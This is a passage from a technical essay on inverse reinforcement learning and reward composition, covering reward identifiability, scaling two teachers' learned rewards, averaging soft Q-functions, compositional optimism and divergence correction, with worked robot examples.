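so that h can absorb the shaping and leave the reward in g. Fu and colleagues prove that this recovers the true reward up to a constant if the dynamics are deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the map satisfies a technical condition that lets the method separate the current state's contribution from the next state's. They also prove a converse: only a reward of this kind can stay correct under every possible change in dynamics.

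In experiments, AIRL imitated about as well as an earlier adversarial method that doesn't recover a reward, and did much better when the environment changed. Rawat and Rust describe the most striking case, in which a simulated four-legged ant had to walk after losing the use of two legs. The earlier method failed completely, while the AIRL reward let the ant learn a new crawling gait.

The restriction works well enough for "recharge and stay off lava", but it works for "dry off before recharging" only if the state records whether the robot is wet. Rawat and Rust add that economists can rarely use the restriction, because the costs they study usually depend on what people do.

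Another option is to prefer simple rewards. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that may change over time, which are more ambiguous because each time step adds a new set of unknowns. They give one algorithm that finds the reward with the fewest changes that fits the demonstrations, and another that looks for a reward that uses as few features as possible. They also note that there is no general consensus on how to choose among the rewards that fit. If an agent walks from A to B, it may like B or dislike A, and simplicity doesn't favor either explanation.

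All of this work reduces the ambiguity about shaping, but it doesn't determine the scale. As in the corridor, multiplying a teacher's reward and temperature by the same number leaves the behaviour unchanged in every environment and at every discount factor. So we could watch Ben teach in a hundred buildings and still not know whether he is clumsy or the kitchen is unimportant.

Cao and colleagues assume that the temperature is known, while Fu and colleagues and Shehab and colleagues set it to 1. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also set it to 1, and explain that they can do so without loss of generality because they measure the reward in units of the teacher's temperature. This is correct for their problem, which has one teacher. With two teachers, the two rewards are in different units, and adding them is like adding a price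 in dollars to a price in yen.

Hao and colleagues make transfer to a new environment more accurate. The obvious procedure estimates the reward first and then plans with it, so any error in the estimate carries into the plan. They solve both problems together, which cancels the first-order effect of one kind of estimation error, and they test this in a simulator of sepsis treatment. But better estimation can't supply information that the demonstrations lack. With unlimited data the two procedures give the same answer, and that answer still depends on a convention that picks one reward from all those that fit.

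### Teachers of unknown rationality

Learning the temperature along with the reward is a special case of learning a person's planner and reward together. A planner is a rule that turns rewards into behaviour, and it includes all of the person's biases. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone can't solve the general problem, because for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The simplest example is a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour.

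The main result of "Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents" is that preferring simple explanations doesn't help identify a person's reward. The paper measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. A realistic account of human biases is long, while a reward of zero with a planner that ignores it takes hardly more than a description of the behaviour itself, so the preference favours this useless explanation. Another explanation, about as short as the true one, is that the person wants the exact opposite of the true reward and always fails to get it.

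In the parking example, this opposite explanation uses a negative temperature. The reward (0, −2, −1.5) with a temperature of −4 gives exactly Ben's probabilities. Adding this reward to Ana's gives (2, −2, 0), so the robot stays as far from Ben's goal as it can.

Armstrong and Mindermann concede that program length depends on the programming language, and they argue for their result only in languages they consider reasonable. An engineer could also dismiss the opposite explanation immediately, since people who teach a task are normally trying to do it. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a normative assumption that is simple and plausible but impossible to deduce from behaviour alone.

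Ruling out absurd explanations isn't enough for Ana and Ben, though. Nobody doubts that Ben wants the robot near the kitchen, but adding his reward to Ana's still requires knowing how his level of noise compares with hers. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the ambiguity about constants and positive scale as unproblematic because it doesn't change how a person ranks the options. That is true of a single reward, but the example shows that scale determines the outcome when two rewards are added.

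Real teachers are also not exactly soft-optimal. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that people discount the future differently from the standard model and often care about risk. They cite experiments in which a wrong model of the teacher led to large errors in the learned reward.

### Normalising the learned rewards

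One reply is to rescale the learned rewards before adding them, for instance so that each one's best action gets 1 and its worst gets 0. Ana's reward becomes (1, 0, 0.75) and Ben's becomes (0, 1, 0.75), whatever his temperature. The sum is (1, 1, 1.5), so the robot correctly waits in the hallway.

But normalisation works here only because the two tasks have equal stakes. If Ben's demonstrations contain little noise and the kitchen matters little, the robot learns and normalises the same rewards and waits in the hallway again, although the charger is now the better choice. Normalisation replaces the assumption that both teachers are equally noisy with the assumption that the gap between the best and the worst action matters equally in both tasks.

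The result also depends on which actions the designer lists. Suppose the designer adds a fourth place to park, in the kitchen doorway, where the robot blocks everyone's way. Parking there has a reward of 0 for task 1 and −8 for task 2. The true sums are now 2, 2, 3 and −8, so the hallway is still best.

| After rescaling | Charger | Kitchen | Hallway | Doorway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
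| Task 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.8 | 1 | 1.7 | 0 |

The robot moves to the charger because of the doorway, an option it was never going to choose. The doorway widens the range of the reward for task 2, so rescaling shrinks the differences between the other three places.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use a different convention, in which rewards can't be negative and must add up to 1 over all states and actions. They study several imperfect teachers of the same task. Their method takes a declared limit on how far each teacher may fall short of the best possible performance, and keeps only the rewards consistent with all of these limits.

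Adding teachers can only shrink the set of remaining rewards. If the teachers vary enough, the set can come close to the right one even if none of them is nearly optimal. Kim and colleagues also construct cases where maximum entropy IRL with a separate temperature for each teacher keeps a fixed error that their method avoids. This is an advance for a single task. But the declared shortfalls are in units of the normalised reward, so they compare a teacher with the best performance at the same task and don't compare one task with another.

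Economists usually fix the unknown constants instead. They choose one action in each state, called the anchor, and assume they know its reward. Rawat and Rust warn that this is "far from innocuous". If the assumed reward is wrong, the model can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people do when circumstances change.

An anchor is sometimes justified. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people who read serial fiction online. A reader who quits neither pays nor gains anything afterward, so the researchers could set the reward for quitting to zero.

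An anchor of this kind would partly fix the problem with the minimum. If switching the robot off is worth zero in both tasks, shifting one reward by 3 would contradict the anchor. The minimum of Ana's and Ben's learned rewards is then (0, 0, 0.375), so the hallway correctly scores highest even though Ben's temperature is wrong.

The scale can still change which place has the higher minimum. Suppose a place by the window is worth 1 for task 1 and 1.9 for task 2. Its true minimum is 1, below the hallway's 1.5. After Ben's temperature divides his reward by 4, the window's minimum is 0.475 and the hallway's is 0.375.

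To recover the scale as well, the designer needs something whose value is known in both tasks. Suppose each teacher sometimes chooses between two equally good places, one of which takes a minute longer to reach. Ana's choices imply that a minute's delay lowers her reward by 0.4 units, and Ben's imply 0.1. If a minute's delay is equally bad in both tasks, Ben's reward should be multiplied by four, which turns (0, 0.5, 0.375) back into (0, 2, 1.5). The designer can also fix the scale by learning the two tasks jointly, from behaviour that involves both.

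Assuming that a minute's delay is equally bad under both rewards is a better basis for combining them than rescaling them to the same range, because the designer can ask Ana and Ben whether the assumption is true. It may be false, because a minute's delay is probably worse when the robot's battery is nearly empty than when the robot is on its way to the kitchen.

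## Adding Q-functions to do two tasks at once

Suppose Ana and Ben agree on an exchange rate, so the robot knows which weighted sum of their rewards to maximise. It still needs a policy for that sum, and ten tasks allow 1,013 combinations of two or more, each of which would need its own training. *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues, 2018) instead proposes training a soft Q-function for each task separately, averaging the Q-functions, and acting on the average. The paper defines "do X and Y" as maximising the average of the two rewards.

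### The averaging rule

Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards of two tasks, and let Q₁ and Q₂ be their soft Q-functions at temperature 1, with policies π₁ and π₂. The composite reward is r_C = ½(r₁ + r₂), and the rule is

Q_avg(s,a) = ½(Q₁(s,a) + Q₂(s,a))

π_avg(a|s) ∝ exp(Q_avg(s,a)) ∝ √(π₁(a|s) · π₂(a|s))

The last step works because log π₁ equals Q₁ − V₁, and V₁ is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. The composed policy is therefore a product of the two separate policies, as *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (Hunt, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) points out. An action stays likely only if both policies give it a fairly high probability.

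| | Left | Straight on | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy for task 1 | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| Policy for task 2 | 1% | 50% | 49% |
| Composed policy | 13% | 75% | 12% |

Going straight is not the highest-valued action for task 1 and is only narrowly the highest-valued for task 2, but it is the only action that suits both tasks.

Potential shaping does not change the composed policy, under the same conditions as for the weighted sum of rewards. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from Q(s,a) for every action, so it cancels here too.

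Averaging is exact for a task with a single decision. The Q-functions in the parking example are just the rewards, so the average correctly ranks the hallway first. Errors appear only when the robot has more choices to make later.

### Why the average is too high

Suppose a robot with temperature 1 and no discounting first chooses between two branches. The contested branch leads to a fork, where turning left gives a reward of 10 for task 1 and 0 for task 2, and turning right reverses these rewards. The shared branch gives a reward of 6 for each task and involves no further choice.

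| | Contested branch | Shared branch |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value for task 1 | 10.00 | 6 |
| Q-value for task 2 | 10.00 | 6 |
| Averaged Q-value | 10.00 | 6 |
| True composite value | 5.69 | 6 |

An agent that cared only about task 1 would turn left at the fork, and one that cared only about task 2 would turn right, so each values the contested branch at about 10. The robot can turn only one way, and either turn has a composite reward of 5. The free choice between the two turns adds an entropy of log 2 ≈ 0.69.

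The robot acts on the averaged Q-values and takes the contested branch 98 percent of the time. An agent that is soft-optimal for the composite reward takes the shared branch 58 percent of the time. Its preference is weak because the shared branch's value of 6 is only slightly higher than the contested branch's 5.69. The robot's mistake is worse if the shared branch gives a reward of 9 for both tasks. The soft-optimal agent then takes the shared branch 96 percent of the time, but the robot still takes the contested one 73 percent of the time.

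Hunt and colleagues call this error "compositional optimism", because the average counts on achieving the best returns of both tasks at once. To see how large the error is in one state, substitute Q₁ = V₁ + log π₁ and Q₂ = V₂ + log π₂ into the soft maximum of the average:

log Σₐ exp(½(Q₁ + Q₂)) = ½(V₁ + V₂) + log Σₐ √(π₁π₂)

The sum of √(π₁π₂) over all actions is 1 if the two policies are identical and less than 1 otherwise, so its logarithm is zero or negative. The soft maximum of the average Q-function is therefore never larger than the average of the two soft maxima.

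Averaging the Bellman equations for the two tasks gives

Q_avg(s,a) = r_C(s,a) + γ · E[½(V₁(s′) + V₂(s′))]

The Bellman equation for the true composite Q-function, Q_C, uses the soft maximum of Q_C in place of ½(V₁ + V₂). Suppose we start from Q_avg and repeatedly apply the Bellman equation for r_C. The first pass replaces the average of the soft maxima with the soft maximum of the average, which is never larger, so the estimate falls or stays the same. Later passes can't raise it either, and the estimates converge to Q_C. So Q_avg is never below Q_C.

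*Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2023) shows that this overestimate also occurs for agents that always take the best action, and for any positive weights. For such an agent, the contested branch is worth 5, but the averaged Q-value is 10.

### How large the error can be

The amount lost in one state, −log Σₐ √(π₁π₂), is half the Rényi divergence of order ½ between the two policies. This divergence, written D½ below, measures how little two probability distributions overlap. It is zero for identical policies and infinite if no action has positive probability under both. At the fork it is 8.61, and half of that is 4.31, the difference between 10.00 and 5.69.

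In their Lemma 1, Haarnoja and colleagues add up these losses over the future:

Q_avg(s,a) ≥ Q_C(s,a) ≥ Q_avg(s,a) − C(s,a)

C(s,a) = γ · E[½ D½(π₁(·|s′), π₂(·|s′)) + max over a′ of C(s′,a′)]

C has the form of a Bellman equation with half the divergence as its reward. It is the value of an adversary who steers the agent towards the states where the two policies overlap least. (The lemma as printed leaves out the factor ½, which does appear in the proof. The printed version is still true, but its bound is twice as loose.)

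Lemma 1 concerns the accuracy of the averaged Q-values. Theorem 1 concerns the return of an agent that acts on them:

value of π_avg ≥ Q_C(s,a) − R(s,a)

R(s,a) = γ · E[C(s′,a′) + R(s′,a′)], with a′ drawn from π_avg

The loss is therefore small if the two policies overlap well in the states that the composed policy can reach, because a mistaken forecast does little harm where both tasks call for much the same behaviour.

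Haarnoja and colleagues say the bound is probably quite loose, and the examples support this. With two branches, counting entropy, the composed policy loses 0.76 compared with the soft-optimal one, while the theorem allows a loss of 4.23. The gap can grow in longer tasks. Suppose π₁ goes left 90 percent of the time in every state and π₂ goes left 50 percent of the time. This difference adds only 0.11 per state, but with a discount factor of 0.9, C comes to 1.0 and R to 9.0. Both recursions add up over the whole future, so the allowed loss grows roughly with the square of the planning horizon.

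The bound also takes a lot of computation. Finding C exactly means solving another decision problem of the same size as the composite task, and an engineer with the computing power for that could solve the composite task instead. Adamczyk and colleagues mention a substitute that is easier to compute, the largest one-step error anywhere divided by 1 − γ, but this is looser still. In practice, the theorem helps more with choosing tasks that will combine well than with certifying a particular robot.

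### Policies without randomness

If two deterministic policies choose different actions in some state, their divergence there is infinite, and the bound is useless for any agent that might reach that state. Haarnoja and colleagues conclude that deterministic policies are poorly suited to composition and that soft-optimal ones, which spread probability across more actions, should combine better.

The error of a deterministic agent is finite, though. At a general temperature α, the error in one state is α times half the divergence. As α falls towards zero, the divergence at the fork grows without limit, but the error tends to 5, the difference between an averaged value of 10 and a true value of 5. An infinite divergence means only that we can't determine the error from the policies, because teachers who never make mistakes don't show how much reward they would lose by compromising.

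Adamczyk and colleagues therefore compute the error from the Q-functions instead of the policies. This lets them bound the composite value from below and above, and also bound the loss, for ordinary reinforcement learning too. Their result qualifies Haarnoja and colleagues' remark that no guarantee is possible without entropy.

### Agents that do neither task

Russell and Zimdars had noticed the overestimate much earlier. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003), they built an agent from several subagents, each with its own reward. Each subagent reported a Q-value for every action, and a central arbitrator chose the action whose Q-values had the highest sum. The agent's behavior was suboptimal if the subagents learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that values an action as if the best action for that subagent's own reward would follow. It was optimal if they used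 Sarsa, which values an action by what the whole agent actually does next.

With Sarsa, the contested branch in the two-branch example is worth 5 for each task if the robot turns left half of the time at the fork, so the shared branch correctly comes out ahead. But Sarsa's values depend on which other tasks the agent is pursuing, so the subagents have to relearn them for each new combination, which averaging was meant to avoid.

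The overestimate can also stop an agent from doing anything. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that can achieve goal 1, achieve goal 2 or stay put. Suppose each goal is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. Achieving either goal ends the episode and rules out the other, so it has a summed Q-value of 1. Staying put has a summed Q-value of 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, because both goals remain available on the next step. The agent faces the same choice at every step, so it stays put forever.

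Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. They also find one in ordinary navigation, where an agent stands against a wall with three pieces of fruit nearby. Any move towards one piece leads away from the other two. With a discount factor of 0.9, bumping into the wall has a summed Q-value of 2.43, while each move towards a piece of fruit has 2.36, so the agent keeps bumping into the wall.

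Attractors provably can't occur if no action is ever worse for any task than losing a turn. Few problems meet this condition, and navigation problems usually don't. A low discount factor also prevents attractors in deterministic tasks where rewards are never negative and the agent can undo every move. With four possible moves, the discount factor must be at most ⅓, so a reward five steps away counts for at most 0.4 percent of its size. The agent then avoids attractors but may have little reason to walk to a distant goal.

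Sarsa doesn't solve the separate problem of differences in scale. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a rabbit with one module for finding food and another for avoiding a wolf. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, as might happen if another programmer had written it, an agent that added up Sarsa values scored lower. This is the same problem as with Ben's joystick, and here it arises with hand-written rewards.

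Simpkins and Isbell's solution is an arbitrator that learns which module's action to take in each situation. It doesn't compare Q-values across modules, so rescaling one module's values has no effect. But the arbitrator needs a reward of its own, which somebody has to write. In the experiment it received 1 for food, 0.5 for a step without food or wolf, and 0 for meeting the wolf. These rewards set the value of food relative to safety, which the two modules lacked. Simpkins and Isbell also used them to score the agents, which gave the arbitrator some advantage.

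### Pushing a cylinder and stacking blocks

The theory allows large errors, so averaging has to be tested on actual tasks. Haarnoja and colleagues first tested it in simulation, with an arm that pushes a cylinder across a table. They trained three policies to push the cylinder to the left, middle or right of the table (x = −1, 0 or 1), regardless of y, and a fourth to push it to the bottom (y = −1), regardless of x. They then merged the fourth policy with each of the other three and compared the results with policies trained directly on the combined rewards.

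The comparison covered three algorithms. Soft Q-learning produces soft-optimal policies. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) learns a policy that chooses a single action in each state. Normalized advantage functions (NAF) restrict the Q-function to a quadratic in the action, so it has only one peak. The table gives the average distance between the cylinder and its target.

| Target | Soft Q-learning | DDPG | NAF |
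|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left, trained directly | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Bottom left, merged | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Bottom middle, trained directly | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Bottom middle, merged | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Bottom right, trained directly | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Bottom right, merged | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.43 |

The merged policy had the smaller error in seven of the nine comparisons, tied in one and did clearly worse in one. Most of the differences are small compared with the variation Haarnoja and colleagues report. A merged policy can't beat an optimal one, so where it won, the directly trained policy must have been suboptimal. Overall, averaging did about as well on these tasks as training from scratch.

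Averaging the Q-functions was also much faster. Soft Q-learning and DDPG still required training a network to turn the averaged Q-values into actions, but this used data from the earlier training and took almost no time. Training a new soft Q-function for the combined task on the same data didn't converge in a reasonable time.

The merged policy did more than blend the behaviors of the two separate policies. In one pairing, it pushed the cylinder to where the two target lines cross, although one of the separate policies never pushed it near there.

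DDPG composed well on all three targets, although the bound doesn't apply to it. The choice of tasks probably explains this. Any y position is equally good for the task of reaching x = −1, so a policy can meet the other requirement and still do almost as well on that task. Two deterministic policies may choose different actions here, which makes their divergence infinite, while the overestimate stays small. The experiment therefore supports averaging for tasks with little conflict, but it doesn't show that a composable policy needs entropy.

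The second test used Sawyer, a real robot arm with seven joints. Haarnoja and colleagues trained one policy to stack Lego blocks and another to avoid a fixed obstacle, then ran each policy and their combination ten times with the obstacle in place.

| Policy | What happened at the obstacle | Successful stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance only | avoided it and brought the block near the target | 0 of 10 |
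| Stacking only | collided every time | 3 of 10 |
| Combined | avoided it every time | 10 of 10 |

This is an impressive result for a policy that needed no further practice on the robot. But ten runs are weak evidence of safety, since a policy that fails 26 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of ten successes in a row. The two tasks were also compatible by design. The avoidance policy received a reward for moving towards the target block as well as for avoiding the obstacle, so both policies headed for the same place and differed mainly in the route.

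Haarnoja and colleagues wrote all the rewards by hand. For stacking, they added a term that rewards precision when the block is almost in place and another that rewards pressing down. Because none of the rewards came from demonstrations, nobody had to guess a teacher's temperature. The designers could also choose the scales themselves. The experiments show that averaging Q-functions can produce a good policy for a sum of rewards that someone has chosen sensibly.

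### Three ways into the lava

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues correctly object that such an agent may still walk into the lava. This can happen for three reasons, each with its own remedy.

Suppose a robot with a low battery has two tasks, recharging and avoiding lava. It can take a safe route to a distant charger, or a shortcut to a fork. At the fork, it can go through lava to a nearby charger or turn away and run out of battery. The temperature is 1 and there is no discounting.

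| | Recharging | Avoiding lava | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Shortcut, then through the lava | 10 | −12 | −1 |
| Shortcut, then turn away | −10 | 0 | −5 |

One cause is the same trade-off as in the gridworld. If the penalty for lava were 2 instead of 12, the lava route would average 4 and beat the safe route, even for a perfect planner. Neither averaging Q-functions nor soft optimality causes this. The remedy is a higher penalty, here anything above 4, and it has the same limits as in the gridworld.

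At a penalty of 12, the safe route is clearly the best under the composite reward, but the composed policy isn't optimal for that reward. The shortcut is worth 10 in the recharging task, where the robot would go on through the lava, and 0 in the lava task, where it would turn away. The average is 5, which is more than the safe route's 3, so the robot takes the shortcut 88 percent of the time. At the fork it can't both recharge and avoid the lava, and going through the lava is the better of the two remaining options. Overall it enters the lava 86 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 percent for an agent that is soft-optimal for the composite reward.

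Raising the lava penalty doesn't fix this, because the shortcut's value in the lava task is 0 however large the penalty is. With a penalty above 20, the robot still takes the shortcut, but then turns away at the fork and runs out of battery. Theorem 1 doesn't rule out walking through the lava either. On this map, it guarantees only that the composed policy is worth at least −2.25, and always walking through the lava is worth −1. Two methods do fix the problem: training on the composite reward, or subtracting the overestimate from the averaged Q-values using the exact correction term that Hunt and colleagues derive.

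The remaining 1.8 percent comes from the randomness of a soft-optimal policy, and this risk builds up over time. If a robot walks beside lava with a gap of 5 between the soft Q-values of staying on the path and stepping in, it has a 0.67 percent chance of entering the lava at each step, which adds up to about 49 percent over 100 steps. To keep the total risk over those 100 steps below 1 percent, the gap has to be about 9.2, and every tenfold increase in the number of steps raises the required gap by another 2.3.

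Averaging the Q-functions makes this worse. If the two actions have equal value for the other task, averaging halves the gap to 2.5, and the probability of stepping into the lava rises to 7.6 percent per step. Adding the Q-functions without dividing by two restores the original gap. Acting at a lower temperature also reduces the probability, and always taking the action with the highest value removes this cause of stepping into the lava.

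A designer who wants safety shouldn't necessarily remove entropy from training as well. *Viability of Future Actions* treats an agent's expected future entropy as a rough measure of how many safe actions it will still have. In its experiments, agents trained with entropy avoided places with few safe options, which made them more robust to noise in their actions. A robot could therefore learn soft Q-functions, which favour a wide path over a narrow ledge, and then act on them without randomness. It would still take the shortcut on the map above, since the averaged value of 5 is higher than 3 at any temperature.

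## Correcting the sum when the two policies disagree

An averaged Q-function is too high because it combines the best return from each task as if the agent could achieve both at once. Hunt and colleagues compare this compositional optimism with an older method that underestimates the value, then derive exactly how much to subtract from the average.

### A pessimistic estimate

The older method takes the policies that the robot already has and calculates how well each of them would do at the composite task. Successor features make this calculation cheap. Let φₜ be the list of rewards that the robot receives at step t, one for each task. The successor features of a policy π are the discounted totals

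ψ(s,a) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]

that the robot collects if it takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. For a weighted sum of the tasks with weights w, the value of π is the dot product ψ(s,a) · w, so a new set of weights requires no new learning.

Generalised policy improvement (GPI) then gives each action the highest value that any stored policy would achieve after it:

Q_GPI(s,a) = the largest ψᵢ(s,a) · w over all stored policies i

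André Barreto and colleagues proved in 2017 that a robot acting on these values does at least as well at the composite task as the best stored policy. After any action, the robot could follow the stored policy on which the estimate is based, and choosing again at every step never does worse than that. Hunt and colleagues extend the theorem to soft-optimal agents by including future entropy in the totals.

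GPI is pessimistic because its estimate assumes the robot will follow one of its old policies from the next step on. The two-branch example shows this effect, and the table also includes a variant in which the fork has a third exit, straight ahead, with a reward of 8 for each task.

| Value of the first move | Average of Q-functions | GPI | True composite value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch to the original fork | 10.00 | 5.00 | 5.69 |
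| Branch to the fork with a third exit | 10.13 | 5.72 | 8.09 |
| Shared branch | 6 | 6 | 6 |

GPI correctly ranks the shared branch first in the original fork, where averaging doesn't, but with the third exit only averaging ranks the branches correctly. Each old policy mostly turns towards its own reward of 10, which is worth only 5 to the composite task, so neither policy reveals how good the third exit is.

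### Three pairs of tasks on a grid

Hunt and colleagues find the same pattern in an 8-by-8 grid where the agent moves diagonally. They combine three pairs of tasks with equal weights.

| Pair of tasks | Best composite behaviour | Averaging | GPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right | commit to one side | poor | good |
| Left and up | satisfy both at once | good | inconsistent |
| "Tricky" pair | go to the corner with the shared reward | poor | poor |

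The averaged policy never settles on a direction when one old policy goes left and the other goes right. If they go left and up, GPI often follows only one of them, even though it could move both left and up.

In the tricky pair, the bottom left corner has separate places that give a reward of 1 for one task and nothing for the other. The top right corner gives 0.75 for both. For the composite task, a place in the bottom left is therefore worth 0.5, and the top right is worth 0.75. But each old policy leads to the bottom left, so averaging counts both rewards there. GPI fails because it evaluates a step towards the top right as if the agent would then turn round.

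### The exact correction

The average can be corrected exactly. Take the temperature to be 1 and write a guess for the composite Q-function as the average minus some correction, Q_avg − C. In the Bellman equation for the composite reward, the soft maximum of this guess is

log Σₐ exp(½Q₁ + ½Q₂ − C) = ½(V₁ + V₂) + log Σₐ √(π₁π₂) · exp(−C)

The first term on the right is the one that the averaged Q-function already contains. The new guess is therefore again Q_avg minus a correction, and the new correction is

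C_new(s,a) = −γ · E[log Σₐ′ √(π₁(a′|s′) · π₂(a′|s′)) · exp(−C(s′,a′))]

Repeating this step from C = 0 gives the same sequence of estimates as solving the composite task starting from the averaged Q-function. The corrections converge to a fixed point, where Q_avg − C is the optimal soft Q-function for the composite reward. This is Hunt and colleagues' divergence correction theorem. For weights b and 1 − b, the theorem uses the weighted average of the Q-functions and replaces the square root with π₁^b · π₂^(1−b).

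At the original fork, each policy gives its preferred turn a probability of 99.995 percent and the other turn 0.005 percent, so the two square roots add up to 0.0135, whose logarithm is −4.31. No choices follow the fork, so subtracting 4.31 from the averaged value of 10.00 gives the true value of 5.69. The shared branch involves no later choice, so it needs no correction. At the fork with the third exit, where the two policies overlap more, the correction is only 2.03.

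On the map where averaging sent the robot through the lava, the correction lowers the shortcut's value from 5 to −0.98, below the safe route's 3, so the robot almost always takes the safe route.

The formula for the correction C contains the two policies but not their rewards, so potential shaping can't change C. Two teachers' demonstrations therefore determine the corrected policy under the same conditions as for a weighted sum of rewards.

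### Learning the correction

In a large world, nobody can compute C state by state, so Hunt and colleagues train a neural network to predict C(s,a,b) for every weight b. Each update takes a stored move from s to s′, draws a random b, and adjusts the prediction towards the right-hand side of the equation, calculated with a slightly older copy of the network. A robot arm has infinitely many possible actions, so the sum over actions becomes an integral, which they estimate from 200 sampled actions.

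In principle, the update needs only the experience that trained the two policies. It doesn't need rewards, whereas GPI needs both tasks' rewards for every stored move. This can be an advantage in hand-built experiments, but it matters less with IRL because a computer can evaluate a learned reward on any stored move. The result may mean little, however, in places the teacher never visited.

The experience still has to cover the places that matter for the composite task. Two policies that both head for the bottom left produce little data about the top right. In two of their experiments, Hunt and colleagues had to train an extra policy, used only to collect data, that visited the shared reward. They could design it only because they already knew where the best compromise was. Demonstrations by skilled teachers can also miss the places that matter for the composite task.

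The correction is harder to learn with more than two tasks. The theorem extends easily if we replace the square root with a product of all the policies, each raised to the power of its weight. But with ten tasks, the network has to cover nine independent weights instead of one. Training a separate network for each pair doesn't avoid this, since ten tasks have 45 pairs and the pairwise corrections don't give the correction for a sum of three tasks. Sampling also becomes harder, because the product is large only for actions that are reasonably likely under every policy. Hunt and colleagues suggest that GPI may be more practical for many policies.

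They also try a shortcut for pairs, in which they learn the correction only for equal weights and multiply it by 4b(1 − b) for other weights. They derive this factor by assuming that both policies are bell curves of the same width and that the correction doesn't depend on the action, and they admit that neither assumption is justified. At the original fork with b = 0.75, the shortcut subtracts 3.23 and gives 6.77, below the true value of 7.51. GPI gives 7.50 here and never overestimates, so taking the larger of the two estimates removes most of the error.

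### Tests on simulated bodies

The main experiments repeat the tricky pair, with the same rewards, for four simulated bodies. Hunt and colleagues trained policies for the separate tasks and then tested on the composite task without further training. They compared averaging, GPI and divergence correction against a conditional Q-function, a single network that takes the weight b as an input and learns the composite values directly.

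| Body | Averaging | GPI | Conditional Q-function | Divergence correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point moving in two dimensions | poor | below the best two | finds the shared reward | finds the shared reward |
| Arm with five joints | mostly a single-task target | mostly a single-task target | finds the shared reward | highest returns |
| Jumping ball with three controls | fails | largely succeeds | largely succeeds | largely succeeds |
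| Four-legged ant with eight controls | fails | almost always succeeds | unreliable | almost always succeeds |

In another test, the ant had two tasks that it could not combine. The averaged policy left it stuck between the two targets. GPI and the correction both worked well, and the conditional Q-function did slightly worse.

No other method did well on all of these tasks, which supports the theory. The evidence is limited, though, because each result comes from only three to five training runs, and Hunt and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected averaging to fail. The temperature also needed tuning for each body, from 0.05 for the arm to 1 for the point. At very low temperatures, each policy often found only one way to do its task, so all the methods behaved alike. Very high temperatures made the policies too random to perform well. With rewards from IRL, someone would have to choose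 a temperature that suits both the composition and the teachers.

The conditional Q-function is a strong alternative to learning a correction, because with enough data and both rewards available it also converges to the optimal policy for every weight. Learning the correction is at least as large a problem as learning the composite task, so any advantage has to come from a better starting point. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* provides some evidence of such an advantage. In a spiral maze, the correction for "reach the left wall or the bottom wall" converged much faster than the composite Q-function learned from scratch. The maze was small and its dynamics were known, so this is only weak evidence that the same would hold for robots.

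### Minimum, maximum and negation

The "or" in that maze is a maximum, which Hunt and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* generalises the theorem to any bounded function f of the rewards. The first guess at the composite Q-function is f applied to the old Q-functions. The difference between this guess and the true one is the optimal value function of another task, whose reward measures the guess's single-step error. When f is a weighted average, this gives Hunt and colleagues' correction.

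Adamczyk and colleagues show what one can conclude without learning any correction. Their results cover functions that satisfy certain conditions, and each function falls into one of two groups. A function belongs to the first group if

- it is convex;
- f(x + y) is at most f(x) + f(y), and f(γx) is at most γf(x);
- applying f to the best action's value never gives more than the best value after applying f to every action.

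Then f applied to the old Q-functions is a lower bound on the composite Q-function. If the function is concave and the inequalities point the other way, the result is an upper bound. (Convexity and concavity are unnecessary if the world is deterministic.)

| Composite reward | Bound on the composite Q-function |
|---|---|
| Maximum of the rewards ("or") | at least the larger Q-value |
| Minimum of the rewards ("and") | at most the smaller Q-value |
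| Negative of a reward ("not") | at least minus the Q-value |
| Weighted average | at most the average of the Q-values |

The first two are easy to verify. The maximum of two rewards is never below either one, so an agent that keeps following an old policy earns at least as much as before. The minimum is never above either reward, so no policy can earn more under it than the best policy for either task earns on that task.

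The bound on the other side adds or subtracts a term C, which is again the value of an auxiliary task and has to be learned. C also limits the regret, which is the value the agent loses by acting on f of the old Q-functions instead of optimally. For soft-optimal agents and the concave group, this limit has the same form as Haarnoja and colleagues' bound for averages, so their bound extends to the minimum.

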